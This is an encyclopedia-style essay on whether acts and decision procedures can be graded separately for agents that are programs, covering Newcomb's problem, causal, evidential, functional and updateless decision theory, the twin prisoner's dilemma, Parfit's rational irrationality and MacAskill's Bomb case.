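# Right acts and good procedures in agents that are identical to their algorithms

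## Acts, procedures and programs

Moral philosophers judge which acts are right, and decision theorists judge which acts are rational given what an agent wants and believes. Both also judge the procedure by which an agent arrives at its acts, which may be a habit, a rule of thumb or an explicit calculation. In people, the judgment of the act and the judgment of the procedure can clearly differ. A doctor can follow the best diagnostic method available and still prescribe the wrong drug, and a gambler with no method can back the winning horse. The distinction is harder to see in a computer program, because what the program does is whatever its code returns. Some writers on artificial agents suggest that the act and the procedure are a single thing to judge in such an agent.

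An act is what an agent does on one occasion, such as taking one box from a table. A decision procedure is the process or algorithm that produces the agent's acts. A criterion of rightness is a claim about what makes an act right or rational, and it can be true even if nobody reasons by it.

### The criterion and the procedure

MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, illustrates the difference with chess. The winner is whoever first checkmates the opponent's king, but nobody plays well with only that standard in mind. Good players use heuristics, such as opening with the king's pawn, not bringing the queen out too early, and valuing a rook above a bishop. These heuristics help players meet that standard but can also conflict with it. Against a careless beginner, bringing the queen out on the second move can lead to checkmate on the fourth, so a player can miss the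 best move by following a good rule.

Act utilitarianism has the same structure. Its criterion is that an act is right if and only if no alternative open to the agent would produce a greater sum of wellbeing. Anyone who used this criterion as a procedure would have to work out every consequence of every option for every person before acting. MacAskill suggests that a utilitarian might do better with rules such as almost never lying, being kind to friends and family, and giving a sustainable amount to effective charities. He also points out that learning the truth of utilitarianism could make some people worse by the utilitarian's own standard, for instance because they start to come across as people who use others. Someone who had never heard of the theory could in principle act rightly by it every time.

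The idea is older than its current name. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* quotes the classic utilitarians Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, who each denied that people must have the general good in mind whenever they judge or act. The modern statement came from the philosopher R. Eugene Bales, whose *Act-utilitarianism* (1971) separated accounts of "right-making characteristics" from "decision-making procedures" and argued that a popular family of objections to act utilitarianism failed because the critics had not distinguished the two.

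The Polish-language paper *Czego należy oczekiwać od utylitaryzmu czynów?* (Bales 1973) makes the case at length. The mildest objection is the practical one that someone who stops to calculate the benefits of rescuing a drowning man will let him drown in the meantime. A stronger objection is that calculating leads to a regress. An agent who must choose between A and B by calculating has a third option, C, which is to do the calculation. Deciding whether to do C requires another calculation, which is a fourth option. Another objection, from the philosopher Richard Brandt, concerns a Frenchman in wartime England who heats his room to 70°F although the government has asked everyone to stop at 50°F. He reasons that most people will comply and that a few warm rooms will not lose the war, but if everyone in the country reasoned this way, the war would be lost.

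Bales grants that these objections may damage one procedure, in which an agent estimates and compares the probable consequences of each option, but he denies that they show the criterion is false. The right acts may be those with the greatest utility even if estimating utilities is a hopeless way to find them. He compares this to a person in a burning building who would die if he stopped to work out his body's mass before deciding whether to jump. Nobody would treat that death as evidence against Newton's laws.

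Bales also argues that calling a decision procedure a failure presupposes a criterion of rightness, since for an act utilitarian a failed procedure is one that does not pick out the acts that are right by that criterion. People can therefore use the criterion to grade their rules of thumb, even if no one ever consults it in the moment. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, total return is what makes a stock investment good, but the best way of choosing may be to buy an index fund and stop thinking about it. In the extreme case a criterion is self-effacing, meaning that by its own standard, people should reason by some other rule.

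This also applies to moral theories other than utilitarianism. *Assessing Decision Procedures* (2012) reports the philosopher Fred Feldman's view that any moral theory that gives weight to facts an agent may not know needs both levels, a criterion that mentions those facts and a procedure that the agent can carry out. The essay adds that which procedure is most useful by a given criterion is an empirical question, and that the most useful one need not resemble the criterion at all.

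### Newcomb's problem

In decision theory, the gap between good acts and good procedures is clearest in a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised in 1960 and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives the following version. An agent faces two boxes, a clear one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor who has been right 99% of the time in similar cases has already predicted the choice and left. She put the million in the opaque box if and only if she predicted that the agent would one-box.

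| | She predicted one box | She predicted both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In either column, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* calls this dominance, because two-boxing is better whatever the predictor did. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates this with an imaginary friend who helped pack the boxes and can signal which choice would pay more. She will signal "both" whether the opaque box is empty or full, so the agent can act on that advice without seeing the signal or having such a friend.

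But people nearly always get a million if they take one box and a thousand if they take both. Replacing the agent with a program helps show how large the difference is.

### A program in front of the boxes

A program is an algorithm written as code. Its input here is a description of a situation, and its output is the value it returns on that input, either ONE (take the opaque box) or TWO (take both). For an agent that is a program, the output is its choice in that situation. Suppose that the dollar amounts never vary and that the description includes the predictor's accuracy, a number between 0 and 1. Then a complete program might be as short as this:

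```
choose(situation):
    if situation.accuracy > 0.5005:
        return ONE
    else:
        return TWO
```

The program returns ONE when given Newcomb's problem with a predictor whose accuracy is 0.99, and TWO when the predictor guesses by tossing a coin, with an accuracy of 0.5. The program's policy is the table of its outputs, one for each possible input, regardless of how it computes them.

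Different programs can have the same policy. The threshold in the code is the accuracy at which the two choices earn the same on average. If the accuracy is *p*, one-boxing earns 1,000,000 × *p* on average and two-boxing earns 1,000,000 × (1 − *p*) + 1,000, and these amounts are equal when *p* is 0.5005. A longer program could calculate both averages each time and return ONE only when the first was larger. It would return the same value as the short program on every input, but its procedure would be different, because it compares two options while the short program only checks a number against a threshold. Any grade that depends only on outputs has to be the same for both programs.

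The predictor has an easier time with a program than with a person, since she can read its code or run a copy of it in advance. Say that she is right 99% of the time about programs that return ONE and equally often about programs that return TWO. (It has to be both. An overall success rate of 99% could hide a poor record with whichever kind is rare.) The average winnings are then:

- returning ONE: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
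- returning TWO: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

That is a ratio of ninety to one, and the gap remains large even when prediction is not near-perfect. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* calculates the same averages in pounds for a predictor whom the agent trusts at 95%, and gets £950,000 for taking one box against £51,000 for taking both. But the averages don't affect what is in the opaque box once the predictor has filled it or left it empty. Whatever it contains, returning TWO yields $1,000 more than returning ONE.

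After more than fifty years, philosophers still disagree about whether to take one box or both. One-boxers argue that people who take one box end up richer on average than people who take both, who usually get only $1,000. Two-boxers reply that these averages are misleading. The textbook compares them to the fact that people who fly business class are richer than people who fly economy, though buying the expensive ticket didn't make them rich. On this view, the one-boxers who got rich were lucky to be offered better options, and each would have had another $1,000 if they had taken both boxes.

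### Four theories of choice

Decision theorists have turned these reactions into general theories. The four relevant here all rank options by expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. They differ in what to hold fixed when calculating those probabilities.

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act it expects to cause the best results. Nothing the agent does now can change the contents of the opaque box, so CDT recommends taking both boxes.

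Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent should choose the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. Taking one box would be strong evidence that the million is inside it, so the agent should take one box.

Under functional decision theory (FDT), proposed by Yudkowsky and Soares, an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision function everywhere that function is computed. The predictor used an accurate model of the function, so the agent compares "I return ONE and the box is probably full" with "I return TWO and the box is probably empty", and takes one box.

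Under updateless decision theory (UDT), an agent should follow the policy with the highest expected value by the probabilities it held before it observed anything. By those probabilities, returning ONE in Newcomb's problem has an expected value of $990,000 and returning TWO has an expected value of $11,000, so UDT also recommends taking one box.

EDT, FDT and UDT no longer agree if the opaque box is replaced with a second clear one. In this version, the predictor fills the second box only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind even when both boxes are visibly full. Once the agent sees the million, according to Yudkowsky and Soares, EDT recommends taking both boxes, because the choice gives no further evidence about whether the money is there. FDT still recommends taking one box. UDT does too, because it uses the probabilities from before the agent saw anything.

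### What is left to grade

The theories may not be criteria for the same thing. MacAskill reads CDT and EDT as criteria of rightness, which apply directly to acts. He argues that the case for FDT mostly concerns how much utility an agent will get over its lifetime if it runs FDT, which makes it a case about which procedure to have. Yudkowsky and Soares say they would rather reserve the word "rational" for decision procedures that the best theory of normative action endorses. A causal decision theorist could accept all their figures for FDT agents' winnings and still think that taking one box is a mistake.

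Bales assumed that a standard for procedures would depend on a standard for acts, so that a good rule of thumb is one that leads to more right acts. But an engineer could grade programs by their average winnings, as in the sums above, without judging any single choice. For a person, such a grade would leave something out, because people can fail to follow a good procedure through haste, weakness or lack of sleep. A program's code fixes what it returns on each input, so every output conforms to the code, whether the program is good or bad. A separate grade for the act would therefore have to measure something other than conformity.

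Suppose the engineer has given the highest grade to a program that returns ONE in Newcomb's problem. The program runs and returns ONE. If the agent is the program, is there anything left to grade in its act?

On the one-standard view, a program's acts can't be graded separately from its procedure. On the two-standards view, they can, as in people, so a program whose procedure gets the top grade may still have acted wrongly. On the deliberation view, a program that chooses by comparing options still faces a real question about which act to take, whatever grade its procedure has received.

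## Why a program's choice might have no standard of its own

The best case for the one-standard view has five steps. They draw on several writers, most of whom accept only some of them:

1. The agent is its algorithm.
2. The agent's choice in a situation is the algorithm's output on that input.
3. The algorithm fixes that output.
4. So no other act was open to the agent while its algorithm stayed the same.
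5. So anyone who faults the act is faulting the algorithm.

### From the algorithm to the act

Step 1 says that the agent is its algorithm, which is a stronger claim than that a machine runs an algorithm. Yudkowsky and Soares mention that a cosmic ray could strike a calculator's circuitry and change its answer. If the agent were the machine, a similar accident could make it take both boxes when its code had returned ONE, and a critic could then fault the act and praise the code. If the agent is the algorithm, the accident happened to its hardware, and its choice was still ONE.

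Step 2 separates the choice from whatever follows it. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) discusses a case from the philosopher Arif Ahmed in which Death has announced that he will come for the agent tomorrow. The agent can be in Damascus or Aleppo, and it will die if Death is in the same city. Death has already predicted where the agent will go, and his predictions of its choices are never wrong. But for $1 the agent can buy a truly random coin and let it pick the city. Death can foresee the purchase but can only guess how the coin will land. If the agent values its life at $1,000, buying the coin is worth 0.5 × $1,000 − $1 = $499 on average, and picking a city without it is worth nothing. A good program returns BUY. If the coin then sends the agent to the wrong city, the agent is unlucky but has not made a second, worse choice.

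Step 3 is a mathematical point. Yudkowsky and Soares compare a decision function to a sum, because the function returns the same value on the same input in every possible world, just as 6288 + 1048 is 7336 in every possible world. This also holds for programs that seem to vary their behaviour. If a program learns from experience, its memory is part of its input. If it uses a pseudorandom number generator, the code and the starting number determine the whole sequence, which is why Death could predict a coin of that kind.

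Steps 4 and 5 follow from this. For example, a program might return ONE only when the predictor's accuracy is above 99.5%. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the program returns TWO, and a one-boxer objects that it should have returned ONE. A person can fail to follow a sound rule, but a program can't depart from its own code, so it can return ONE here only if someone changes the code. The one-boxer's objection to the program's act is therefore an objection to its 99.5% threshold.

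The converse doesn't hold, because a program can have faults that don't show in the act at hand. A program that returns ONE on every input does as well as any other against a 99% predictor, but it also takes one box when the predictor tosses a coin, which costs it $1,000 on average. The one-standard view is therefore most plausible as a claim about a single entry in a program's policy. The value the program returns on this input is the agent's act in this situation, so the two must have the same grade.

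### Identity, coherence and design

This claim is easily confused with two others that need different arguments. The identity thesis is the claim just described, that for a program there is nothing to grade apart from the program itself. The coherence thesis is that acts, policies and procedures are different things to grade, but that in a sound theory of rationality the best of each are consistent with one another. The design thesis is that an agent's builder can choose only its code, and so can get only the code right or wrong.

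The design thesis is the easiest to accept, but it implies the least about which acts are right. A causal decision theorist who had to write a program for Newcomb's problem would make it return ONE, because code that exists before the prediction can cause the predictor to fill the box. The same theorist could still think the program makes a mistake when it leaves the $1,000 behind. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill separates the question of what to code into an AI from the question of which acts are rational. He expects the answer to the coding question to be far messier than CDT, EDT or FDT, because it depends on the agent's computing resources and particular facts about its world.

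Yudkowsky and Soares use a question of this kind to argue that FDT is the correct theory of rationality. They say that followers of all three theories could agree that it would be great news to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT, since FDT agents get more of what they want. It would then be strange, they argue, if another theory were correct. MacAskill replies that the procedure he would want for his child depends on what the world is like. If people burned followers of FDT at the stake, he would hope that she followed any other theory. Nobody would take the burnings as evidence that FDT was false, so a parent's hopes are a poor guide to which theory is correct.

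The coherence thesis comes from Abram Demski, who researches FDT and related theories. MacAskill had complained that it was unclear whether FDT was meant to assess acts, agents or procedures. In a comment on MacAskill's critique, Demski agreed that defenders of FDT often use language that confuses these levels. In their view, he wrote, the levels "should be confusable", because the best decision procedures should follow the best policies, which should take the best acts. He added that carefully separating the levels clarifies this argument but does not block it.

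Demski argues that something is wrong with a theory that counts a procedure as good but the acts it produces as wrong. He thinks CDT and EDT both fail this test, since each would recommend switching to FDT for many later problems. His view differs from the identity thesis because asking whether the best procedure takes the best acts only makes sense if procedures and acts are separate things with separate grades.

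Schwarz, a philosopher and critic of FDT, describes a similar inference. He writes that defenders of FDT judge whether a pattern of behaviour is rational by how good it is for the agent. People who take one box when both are transparent fare better than people who take two, so the defenders conclude that the pattern of one-boxing is rational there, and therefore that the act is too.

In ordinary cases, judging policies and judging individual choices lead to the same act. MacAskill imagines someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but who tasted both and preferred the hummus. He objects that a theory that judges choices by the agent's earlier probabilities would recommend the avocado. Demski replies that such a theory ranks policies, and that a policy can include a different choice for each discovery. Suppose the agent's earlier probability of preferring avocado was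 70%, and that eating the preferred sandwich is worth 1 and eating the other is worth 0. Always choosing avocado is then worth 0.7, always choosing hummus 0.3, and choosing whichever the agent turns out to prefer 1. The best policy therefore has the agent choose hummus after finding that it prefers hummus, which is acceptable under any theory of choice. The coherence thesis becomes controversial only in cases like Newcomb's problem with two clear boxes, where the policy with the best average payoff leaves behind money that the agent can see.

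### Who holds the identity thesis

Something close to the identity thesis appears in the discussion of *Dissolving Confusion around Functional Decision Theory*, a 2020 blog post by Stephen Casper. According to a summary written for the Alignment Newsletter, the post rests partly on the principle that decision theory is about what source code an agent should run, not what "choice" it should make with its "free will". One commenter goes further and argues that asking which box to choose is meaningless, because the answer is already set and the predictor knows it.

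The commenter's reason applies too broadly. If a question about what to do becomes meaningless once the answer is fixed, then so does the question of what source code to run, since a running program already has its code. A builder can ask that question before the code exists, but that returns us to the design thesis. The commenter's reason would also apply to people whose choices someone has predicted, so it doesn't distinguish programs from people.

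Yudkowsky and Soares rely on steps 2 and 3 but don't assert step 1. They write that an agent who follows FDT thinks of her decision process as an implementation of a fixed mathematical function. Levinstein and Soares describe agents as instances of a decision algorithm, combined with the agent's degrees of belief and utilities. But an instance of an algorithm is not the algorithm itself, since two computers can run the same program and unplugging one leaves the program intact. Yudkowsky and Soares also say that their talk of a logical object that agents implement is only meant to simplify the exposition, and that they remain agnostic about what computations ultimately are.

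Levinstein and Soares hold that FDT is a guide to which act to perform, and that agents are free to choose among all the available acts. Their slogan, "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action", is advice about how to compare those acts. The agent should consider what would happen if her deliberation reached a different conclusion, and not merely what would happen if her body moved differently. Yudkowsky and Soares add that she should ask what would happen if this very process produced a different conclusion, not what would happen if she used a different process. If faulting an act were the same as faulting the algorithm, it would be natural to ask about a different process.

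Yudkowsky and Soares also need the distinction between procedures and acts, which the identity thesis threatens. Two-boxers complain that Newcomb's problem punishes rational agents. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a problem is unfair if it rewards or punishes agents for the procedure they use, but not if it does so for the acts that someone predicts they will take. Newcomb's predictor pays anyone who predictably takes one box, however they arrive at that choice. She pays the same million to a program that checks a number against a threshold as to one that calculates both averages.

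This defence would fail if penalising an output were the same as penalising a procedure. A supporter of the one-standard view could rescue it by grading algorithms only on their outputs. But then outputs would have a standard after all, and an algorithm's grade would depend on how its outputs met it. Bales similarly graded people's rules of thumb by the acts they lead to.

In *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), as Yudkowsky and Soares report, Yudkowsky compared Newcomb's problem with a case in which a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking, while smoking itself is harmless. Suppose someone offers a follower of CDT two binding commitments, one to take one box and one to give up smoking. The first would take effect before the prediction, and the second before the cancer spreads. She would accept the first, because it makes the million more likely, and reject the second, because it does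 nothing for her health. Yudkowsky used this to argue that an agent could consistently take one box and also smoke. Yudkowsky and Soares argue further that if it is rational to commit oneself to an act in advance, it is also rational to behave, predictably, as if one had done so. This is a form of the coherence thesis, since it gives the act the same grade as the commitment.

The other work, Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), introduced updateless decision theory (UDT), which comes closer to the one-standard view because it does not grade an act separately from the policy. But many programs can share a policy, so even under UDT the act and the code remain separate things to grade.

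The clearest example of combining algorithms with a standard for acts comes from ethics. Greene and Levinstein's *Act Consequentialism Without Free Rides* starts from the familiar question "What if everyone did that?" Their character Molly prefers one presidential candidate but knows her vote will almost certainly make no difference, so staying home seems to have better consequences than voting. Rule consequentialists deal with such cases by evaluating sets of rules instead of individual acts. Greene and Levinstein still evaluate acts, but they also count "algorithmic dependencies" among the connections between acts. These are, roughly, dependencies between the outputs of different agents' decision procedures.

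Molly should therefore ask what would happen if every instance of an algorithm like hers decided as she does in this kind of situation. If enough of the candidate's supporters are sufficiently like her, she should vote. Greene and Levinstein let the required similarity range from exact copies alone to every decision procedure anywhere. Their theory depends on seeing agents as instances of algorithms, but in it "right" and "wrong" apply to Molly's act of voting or staying at home.

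### Two copies of one program

The one-standard view is at its most persuasive when a program plays against a copy of itself. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two players who reason alike sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate. Each must cooperate or defect, and each cares only about its own winnings. In Greene and Levinstein's version the payoffs are as follows:

| | Copy B cooperates | Copy B defects |
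|---|---|---|
| Copy A cooperates | $5 each | A gets $0, B gets $10 |
| Copy A defects | A gets $10, B gets $0 | $1 each |

CDT recommends defecting. Copy A's choice has no effect on what happens in the other room, and A gets more by defecting whatever B does: $10 instead of $5 if B cooperates, and $1 instead of $0 if B defects. The same reasoning applies to B, so two followers of CDT get $1 each. Yudkowsky and Soares use the sums from Newcomb's problem, so that mutual cooperation pays $1,000,000 each and mutual defection pays $1,000 each. They credit the philosopher David Lewis with showing in 1979 that the two problems have the same structure, with the twin in the role of the predictor.

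Now suppose that both players are copies of one program and receive the same input. The program must return the same value in both rooms, so one copy cannot cooperate while the other defects. Only two of the four cells can occur, the one that pays $5 each and the one that pays $1 each. An FDT agent reasons from this and cooperates. Yudkowsky and Soares write in her voice, "The question is how this very course of reasoning should conclude."

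The inputs have to be identical as well as the code. If each copy's input included its room number, a program could defect in room A and cooperate in room B, and all four cells would be possible again. (With these payoffs, the two copies would then collect $10 between them, which is also what two cooperating copies collect.)

Suppose the program cooperates, and a causal decision theorist objects that copy A could have won $10 by defecting against a cooperator. No program can win that $10 against its own copy when both receive the same input. The objection seems to be only an argument for a different program, and that program would do worse. If a programmer rewrote the code to defect, both copies would defect and each would win $1 instead of $5.

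But this argument compares two programs. Any particular program returns a particular value, so once its code is given, only one of the four cells can occur. There are still two ways to compare $5 with $1. A builder can compare a program that cooperates with another that defects. An agent can compare two outputs of its own program, although the program can return only one of them. Yudkowsky and Soares take the agent's approach and accept that it involves counterpossibles, suppositions that contradict mathematics. Someone who holds the identity thesis can use only the builder's approach, and still has to explain why a program's advantage over a different program should determine the grade of its act.

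The case for cooperating doesn't depend on any cell being impossible, either. Suppose the other player is an imperfect copy, which makes the same choice as the program with probability *q*, whichever choice that is. The average winnings are:

- cooperating: 5*q*
- defecting: 1 × *q* + 10 × (1 − *q*) = 10 − 9*q*

Cooperating earns more on average whenever *q* is above 5/7 (about 71%). If the copy matches 90% of the time, cooperating earns $4.50 on average and defecting earns $1.90. All four cells can now occur, but an engineer who grades programs by average winnings will still prefer the one that cooperates. Impossible cells make the example more vivid, but the case for cooperating depends on the averages, which don't resolve the dispute over Newcomb's problem.

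### Where critics attack the argument

Step 4, that no other act was open, depends on what "open" means. If it means "consistent with the agent's algorithm", a program only ever has one open act, but so does any deterministic agent, including a person whose brain follows deterministic laws. In defending FDT, Yudkowsky and Soares write that a deterministic physical agent can really take only one act, and that causal decision theorists nevertheless advise it to imagine several and choose the best. If step 4 removes the standard for a program's acts, it does the same for deterministic people, and the supposed difference between people and programs disappears. Supporters of the deliberation view argue that an act is open, in the sense that matters for choice, as long as the program is still comparing it with others.

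Other critics reject step 1, that the agent is its algorithm. An algorithm is an abstract object, unlike a running machine, which is physical. MacAskill argues that there is no objective fact about which algorithm a physical process is running. If he is right, there may be no single algorithm that the agent is identical to.

A critic can also grant the first four steps and still deny that the act and the algorithm share a grade. A faulty calculator might return 7337 for 6288 + 1048. Given its circuits, it could not have returned anything else, and anyone who faults the answer also faults the calculator. But the standard for the answer is arithmetic, and the calculator is faulty because it gets the answer wrong. 7337 would be wrong even if this were the most accurate calculator on the market.

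## Why a good program might still act wrongly

Supporters of the two-standards view think there is a standard for a program's acts, just as arithmetic is the standard for a calculator's answers. A causal decision theorist would judge the acts by their effects. By that standard, a program that takes one box in Newcomb's problem makes a mistake that costs it $1,000, even if it is the best program anyone could have written for the problem.

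### A criterion and a procedure with the same name

Much of the dispute over FDT depends on an ambiguity in names like "CDT", which can stand for a criterion or a procedure. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave the two separate labels while arguing in the comments on *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, a 2019 question-and-answer thread. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares worked on FDT.) R_CDT is the claim that a decision is rational only if it would cause the largest expected increase in value. P_CDT is the algorithm that takes only actions that are rational under R_CDT. According to Garfinkel, philosophers usually use "CDT" to mean R_CDT, while people who work on AI safety tend to mean P_CDT.

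Someone can believe R_CDT and refuse to build P_CDT. Writing a program is an act, so under R_CDT, whether it is rational depends on what it can be expected to cause. If Newcomb's predictor has not yet made her prediction, it is therefore rational under R_CDT to install a program that returns ONE, and irrational to build P_CDT. Garfinkel was sympathetic to CDT, but he did not want anyone to build AI systems that always act on it, and he didn't think the other supporters he knew wanted that either.

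The best procedure can depend on who is choosing it. Garfinkel imagines an engineer building two AI systems that will meet in a prisoner's dilemma. She wants both to do well. If R_CDT is true, she should give them a procedure that cooperates, since her decision affects what both of them do. But suppose one of the systems, newly switched on, can commit itself to a procedure. Its commitment has no effect on the other system, so by R_CDT it should commit to defecting.

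The labels don't settle which criterion is true. Garfinkel also defined R_UDT, which says that an action is rational only if the best procedure would have chosen it, where the best procedure is the one with the highest expected value over a lifetime. R_UDT is also a claim about acts, and if it is true, the best program never acts wrongly. A defender of FDT replied in the thread that MIRI's researchers were mainly interested in criteria too, and that the theory is called "functional" rather than "algorithmic" partly because it concerns what an agent chooses and not the steps that lead to the choice. So to show that a good program can act wrongly, the two-standards view needs both the distinction between acts and procedures and a criterion for acts that the best program sometimes fails to meet.

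### Grading everything by its own effects

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill uses the term "evaluative focal point" for anything that a theory might grade, such as acts, characters, motives, dispositions, sets of rules or beliefs. A theory can grade a focal point directly or by way of something else. The philosopher Brad Hooker's rule consequentialism grades sets of rules directly, by their consequences, but it grades an act by whether it conforms to the best set. On this view, the right act need not be the one with the best consequences. MacAskill thinks the usual argument for FDT similarly grades decision procedures by their consequences and acts by whether they conform to the best procedure.

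MacAskill's alternative, which he calls global expected utility theory, evaluates everything directly by expected utility. The right act is the one that maximises expected utility, and the same test applies to dispositions and anything else being evaluated. Global CDT is the version that counts only what each thing can be expected to cause. In a prisoner's dilemma where, as MacAskill assumes, the other player would use the money poorly, global CDT can imply both that defecting is the right act and that the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates. The verdict about character would hold if the person will play many times, if a record of cooperation brings further chances to cooperate, or if other people can tell what sort of person they are dealing with.

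According to global CDT, code written in advance to return ONE in Newcomb's problem is rational, but the act of taking one box is irrational. Some writers call this "rational irrationality". MacAskill dislikes the phrase because it suggests that a single thing is both rational and irrational. In his view, the act is irrational but comes from a disposition that is rational to have.

### Theories that recommend against their own use

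CDT is self-effacing in these cases, because by its own standard agents should choose by some other rule. Defenders of FDT count this against CDT. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) considered a similar complaint about the Self-interest Theory, or S, according to which each person has one supremely rational aim, that his own life go as well as possible for him.

Parfit imagines that his car has broken down at midnight in a desert. The only other driver around would take him home for a reward, but he can't pay until he gets there. He can't lie convincingly, and he is "never self-denying", meaning he never does what he believes will be worse for him. Once he was home, paying would be worse for him, so he knows he wouldn't pay. The other driver can tell, and Parfit spends the night in the desert. He would have done better as a person who keeps promises even when doing so is worse for him.

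Parfit says that S is indirectly self-defeating for people like this, but he denies that it fails in its own terms. S implies that being never self-denying is the supremely rational disposition, but the only aim it gives people is that their lives go well. If another disposition would serve that aim better, S implies that they should acquire it. Parfit compares S to a doctor who advises a patient to move to a healthier climate. If the patient ignores the advice and dies, the death is no criticism of the doctor. Some people might be able to change their disposition only by coming to believe a different theory of rationality, and then S would imply that they should believe that theory. Parfit argues that even this would not show that S fails in its own terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly says that moral criteria can be self-effacing without being self-refuting.

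A theory that passes this test might still be false, so Parfit asks whether it can ever be rational to make oneself act irrationally. In his example, which builds on the work of the economist Thomas Schelling, a robber threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless he opens his safe. Refusing is dangerous, and so is giving in, because the robber may kill the whole family to avoid being identified. The man swallows a drug that makes him briefly insane, so that threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug is rational on any plausible theory, and so is staying drugged while the robber is in the house, but what the man does in that state is irrational. Parfit concludes that an act can be irrational even when it comes from motives that it was rational to acquire and would be irrational to lose.

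The philosopher David Gauthier disagreed. He held that an act is rational if it results from a disposition that is in the agent's interests. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, reports Gauthier's objection that the drugged man's crazy acts are rational on anyone's view, because they usefully persuade the robber that threats are pointless. Parfit responds by changing the story so that the robber watches the man take the drug and knows exactly what it does. The crazy acts are then no longer needed to persuade him. The man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them, which achieves nothing but is still rational on Gauthier's view. This robber is like a predictor who has read a program's code, since he knows everything he needs to before the crazy acts begin.

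The paper's title comes from an example set on a desert island, where one man keeps threatening to set off a bomb to make another his slave. The second man makes himself into someone who ignores threats, which is a reasonable bet. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first man threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. Gauthier at one time accepted that it would be rational for the second man to refuse and die. He later held that people need not keep a disposition once they learn that acquiring it made their lives go worse. Parfit replied that the disposition might have saved the man's life in the past, so that acquiring it was good for him overall, but that this would be a poor reason to die over a coconut now.

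Gauthier had also argued that S supports his view, because people who start from S would do better if they came to believe his view instead. Parfit reports the philosopher Shelly Kagan's objection that if S is true, Gauthier's view is false, because the two are incompatible, and if S is false, it doesn't matter what S implies people should believe. The same dilemma faces anyone who cites CDT's recommendation to build FDT agents as evidence that FDT is the true criterion. Demski, in his argument for the coherence thesis, instead treats the recommendation as evidence against CDT. But his argument requires the premise that a true criterion would never recommend a procedure that violates it, and the drug case casts doubt on premises of this kind.

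The drug case shows that some useful dispositions lead to irrational acts, but not that all of them do. The drug wrecks the man's reasoning, whereas a program that returns ONE may have carefully compared what it stands to gain from each choice. A defender of FDT can agree with Parfit about burning the manuscripts and deny that one-boxing is similar. A better example for the two-standards view would be a program that works exactly as intended but whose act is still plainly wrong.

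### Bomb

MacAskill's Bomb comes closer to that. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and anyone who takes it will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent to see which box it would choose. She put a bomb in Left if she predicted Right, and kept Left empty otherwise. She makes one mistake in a trillion trillion (10²⁴) predictions. She left a note saying that she predicted Right. The agent has a happy life. It is the only person left in the universe and will never face another predictor, so it has no reputation to protect.

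Suppose the agent is a program and the simulation also saw a bomb in Left. The program's policy then has two entries, one for seeing a bomb and one for seeing an empty Left box. The second entry should be to take Left, because an empty Left box is free. The table shows how the program fares with each entry for seeing a bomb, where *B* is the loss, in dollars, from burning to death.

| Output on seeing a bomb | Predictor was right | Predictor was wrong | Average loss |
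|---|---|---|---|
| LEFT | no bomb, loses nothing | bomb, loses *B* | *B* × 10⁻²⁴ |
| RIGHT | bomb, pays $100 | no bomb, loses nothing | almost exactly $100 |

Before the prediction, LEFT is the better entry as long as the agent values its life at less than about $10²⁶ (*B*). If *B* is $10 million, returning LEFT costs 10⁻¹⁷ dollars on average. But once the program has received the input "bomb in Left", taking Left costs $10 million and taking Right costs $100. CDT and EDT recommend Right, and FDT recommends Left.

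MacAskill thinks FDT's recommendation violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, a decision-maker that is certain what the world is like and what each option would bring should take the option with the highest payoff. He considers the objection that nobody should be completely certain of an empirical fact, and replies that a very similar principle would cover near-certainty.

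MacAskill doesn't say what the simulation saw, which makes the case ambiguous. A commenter on the critique pointed out that if the simulation saw an empty Left box, a program could return LEFT when there is no bomb and RIGHT when there is one. The predictor would almost always leave Left empty, and after one of her rare mistakes the program would pay $100 and survive. UDT also recommends this policy, so the theories conflict only if the simulation saw a bomb.

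In that version, an agent who sees a bomb can't tell whether it is the real agent or the simulation. The commenter argued that a purely selfish person would still take Right. If he is the simulation, his choice doesn't affect him, because the simulation ends when he makes it, and if he is real, Left will kill him. UDT can't give this answer, because it assigns utilities to whole histories of the world, in which nobody is marked as "me". The commenter considered this a problem for applying UDT to people but not to AI systems, which don't need to have selfish values.

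Demski accepts that the agent should take Left. In his replies to MacAskill, he argues that the prior, the probabilities before anyone sees a box, is part of the problem's definition. He thinks a decision problem should specify clearly how agents come to face it, and that agents should be judged on how they handle that whole arrangement. In Bomb, an agent who would take Left will almost never see a bomb. Demski says that objecting to its policy because of the one exception is like a gambler complaining that a bet at a trillion trillion to one was irrational because it lost. If the description covered only the two boxes and their contents, without the predictor, followers of CDT and EDT would see the same problem, but a follower of FDT would see a radically different one.

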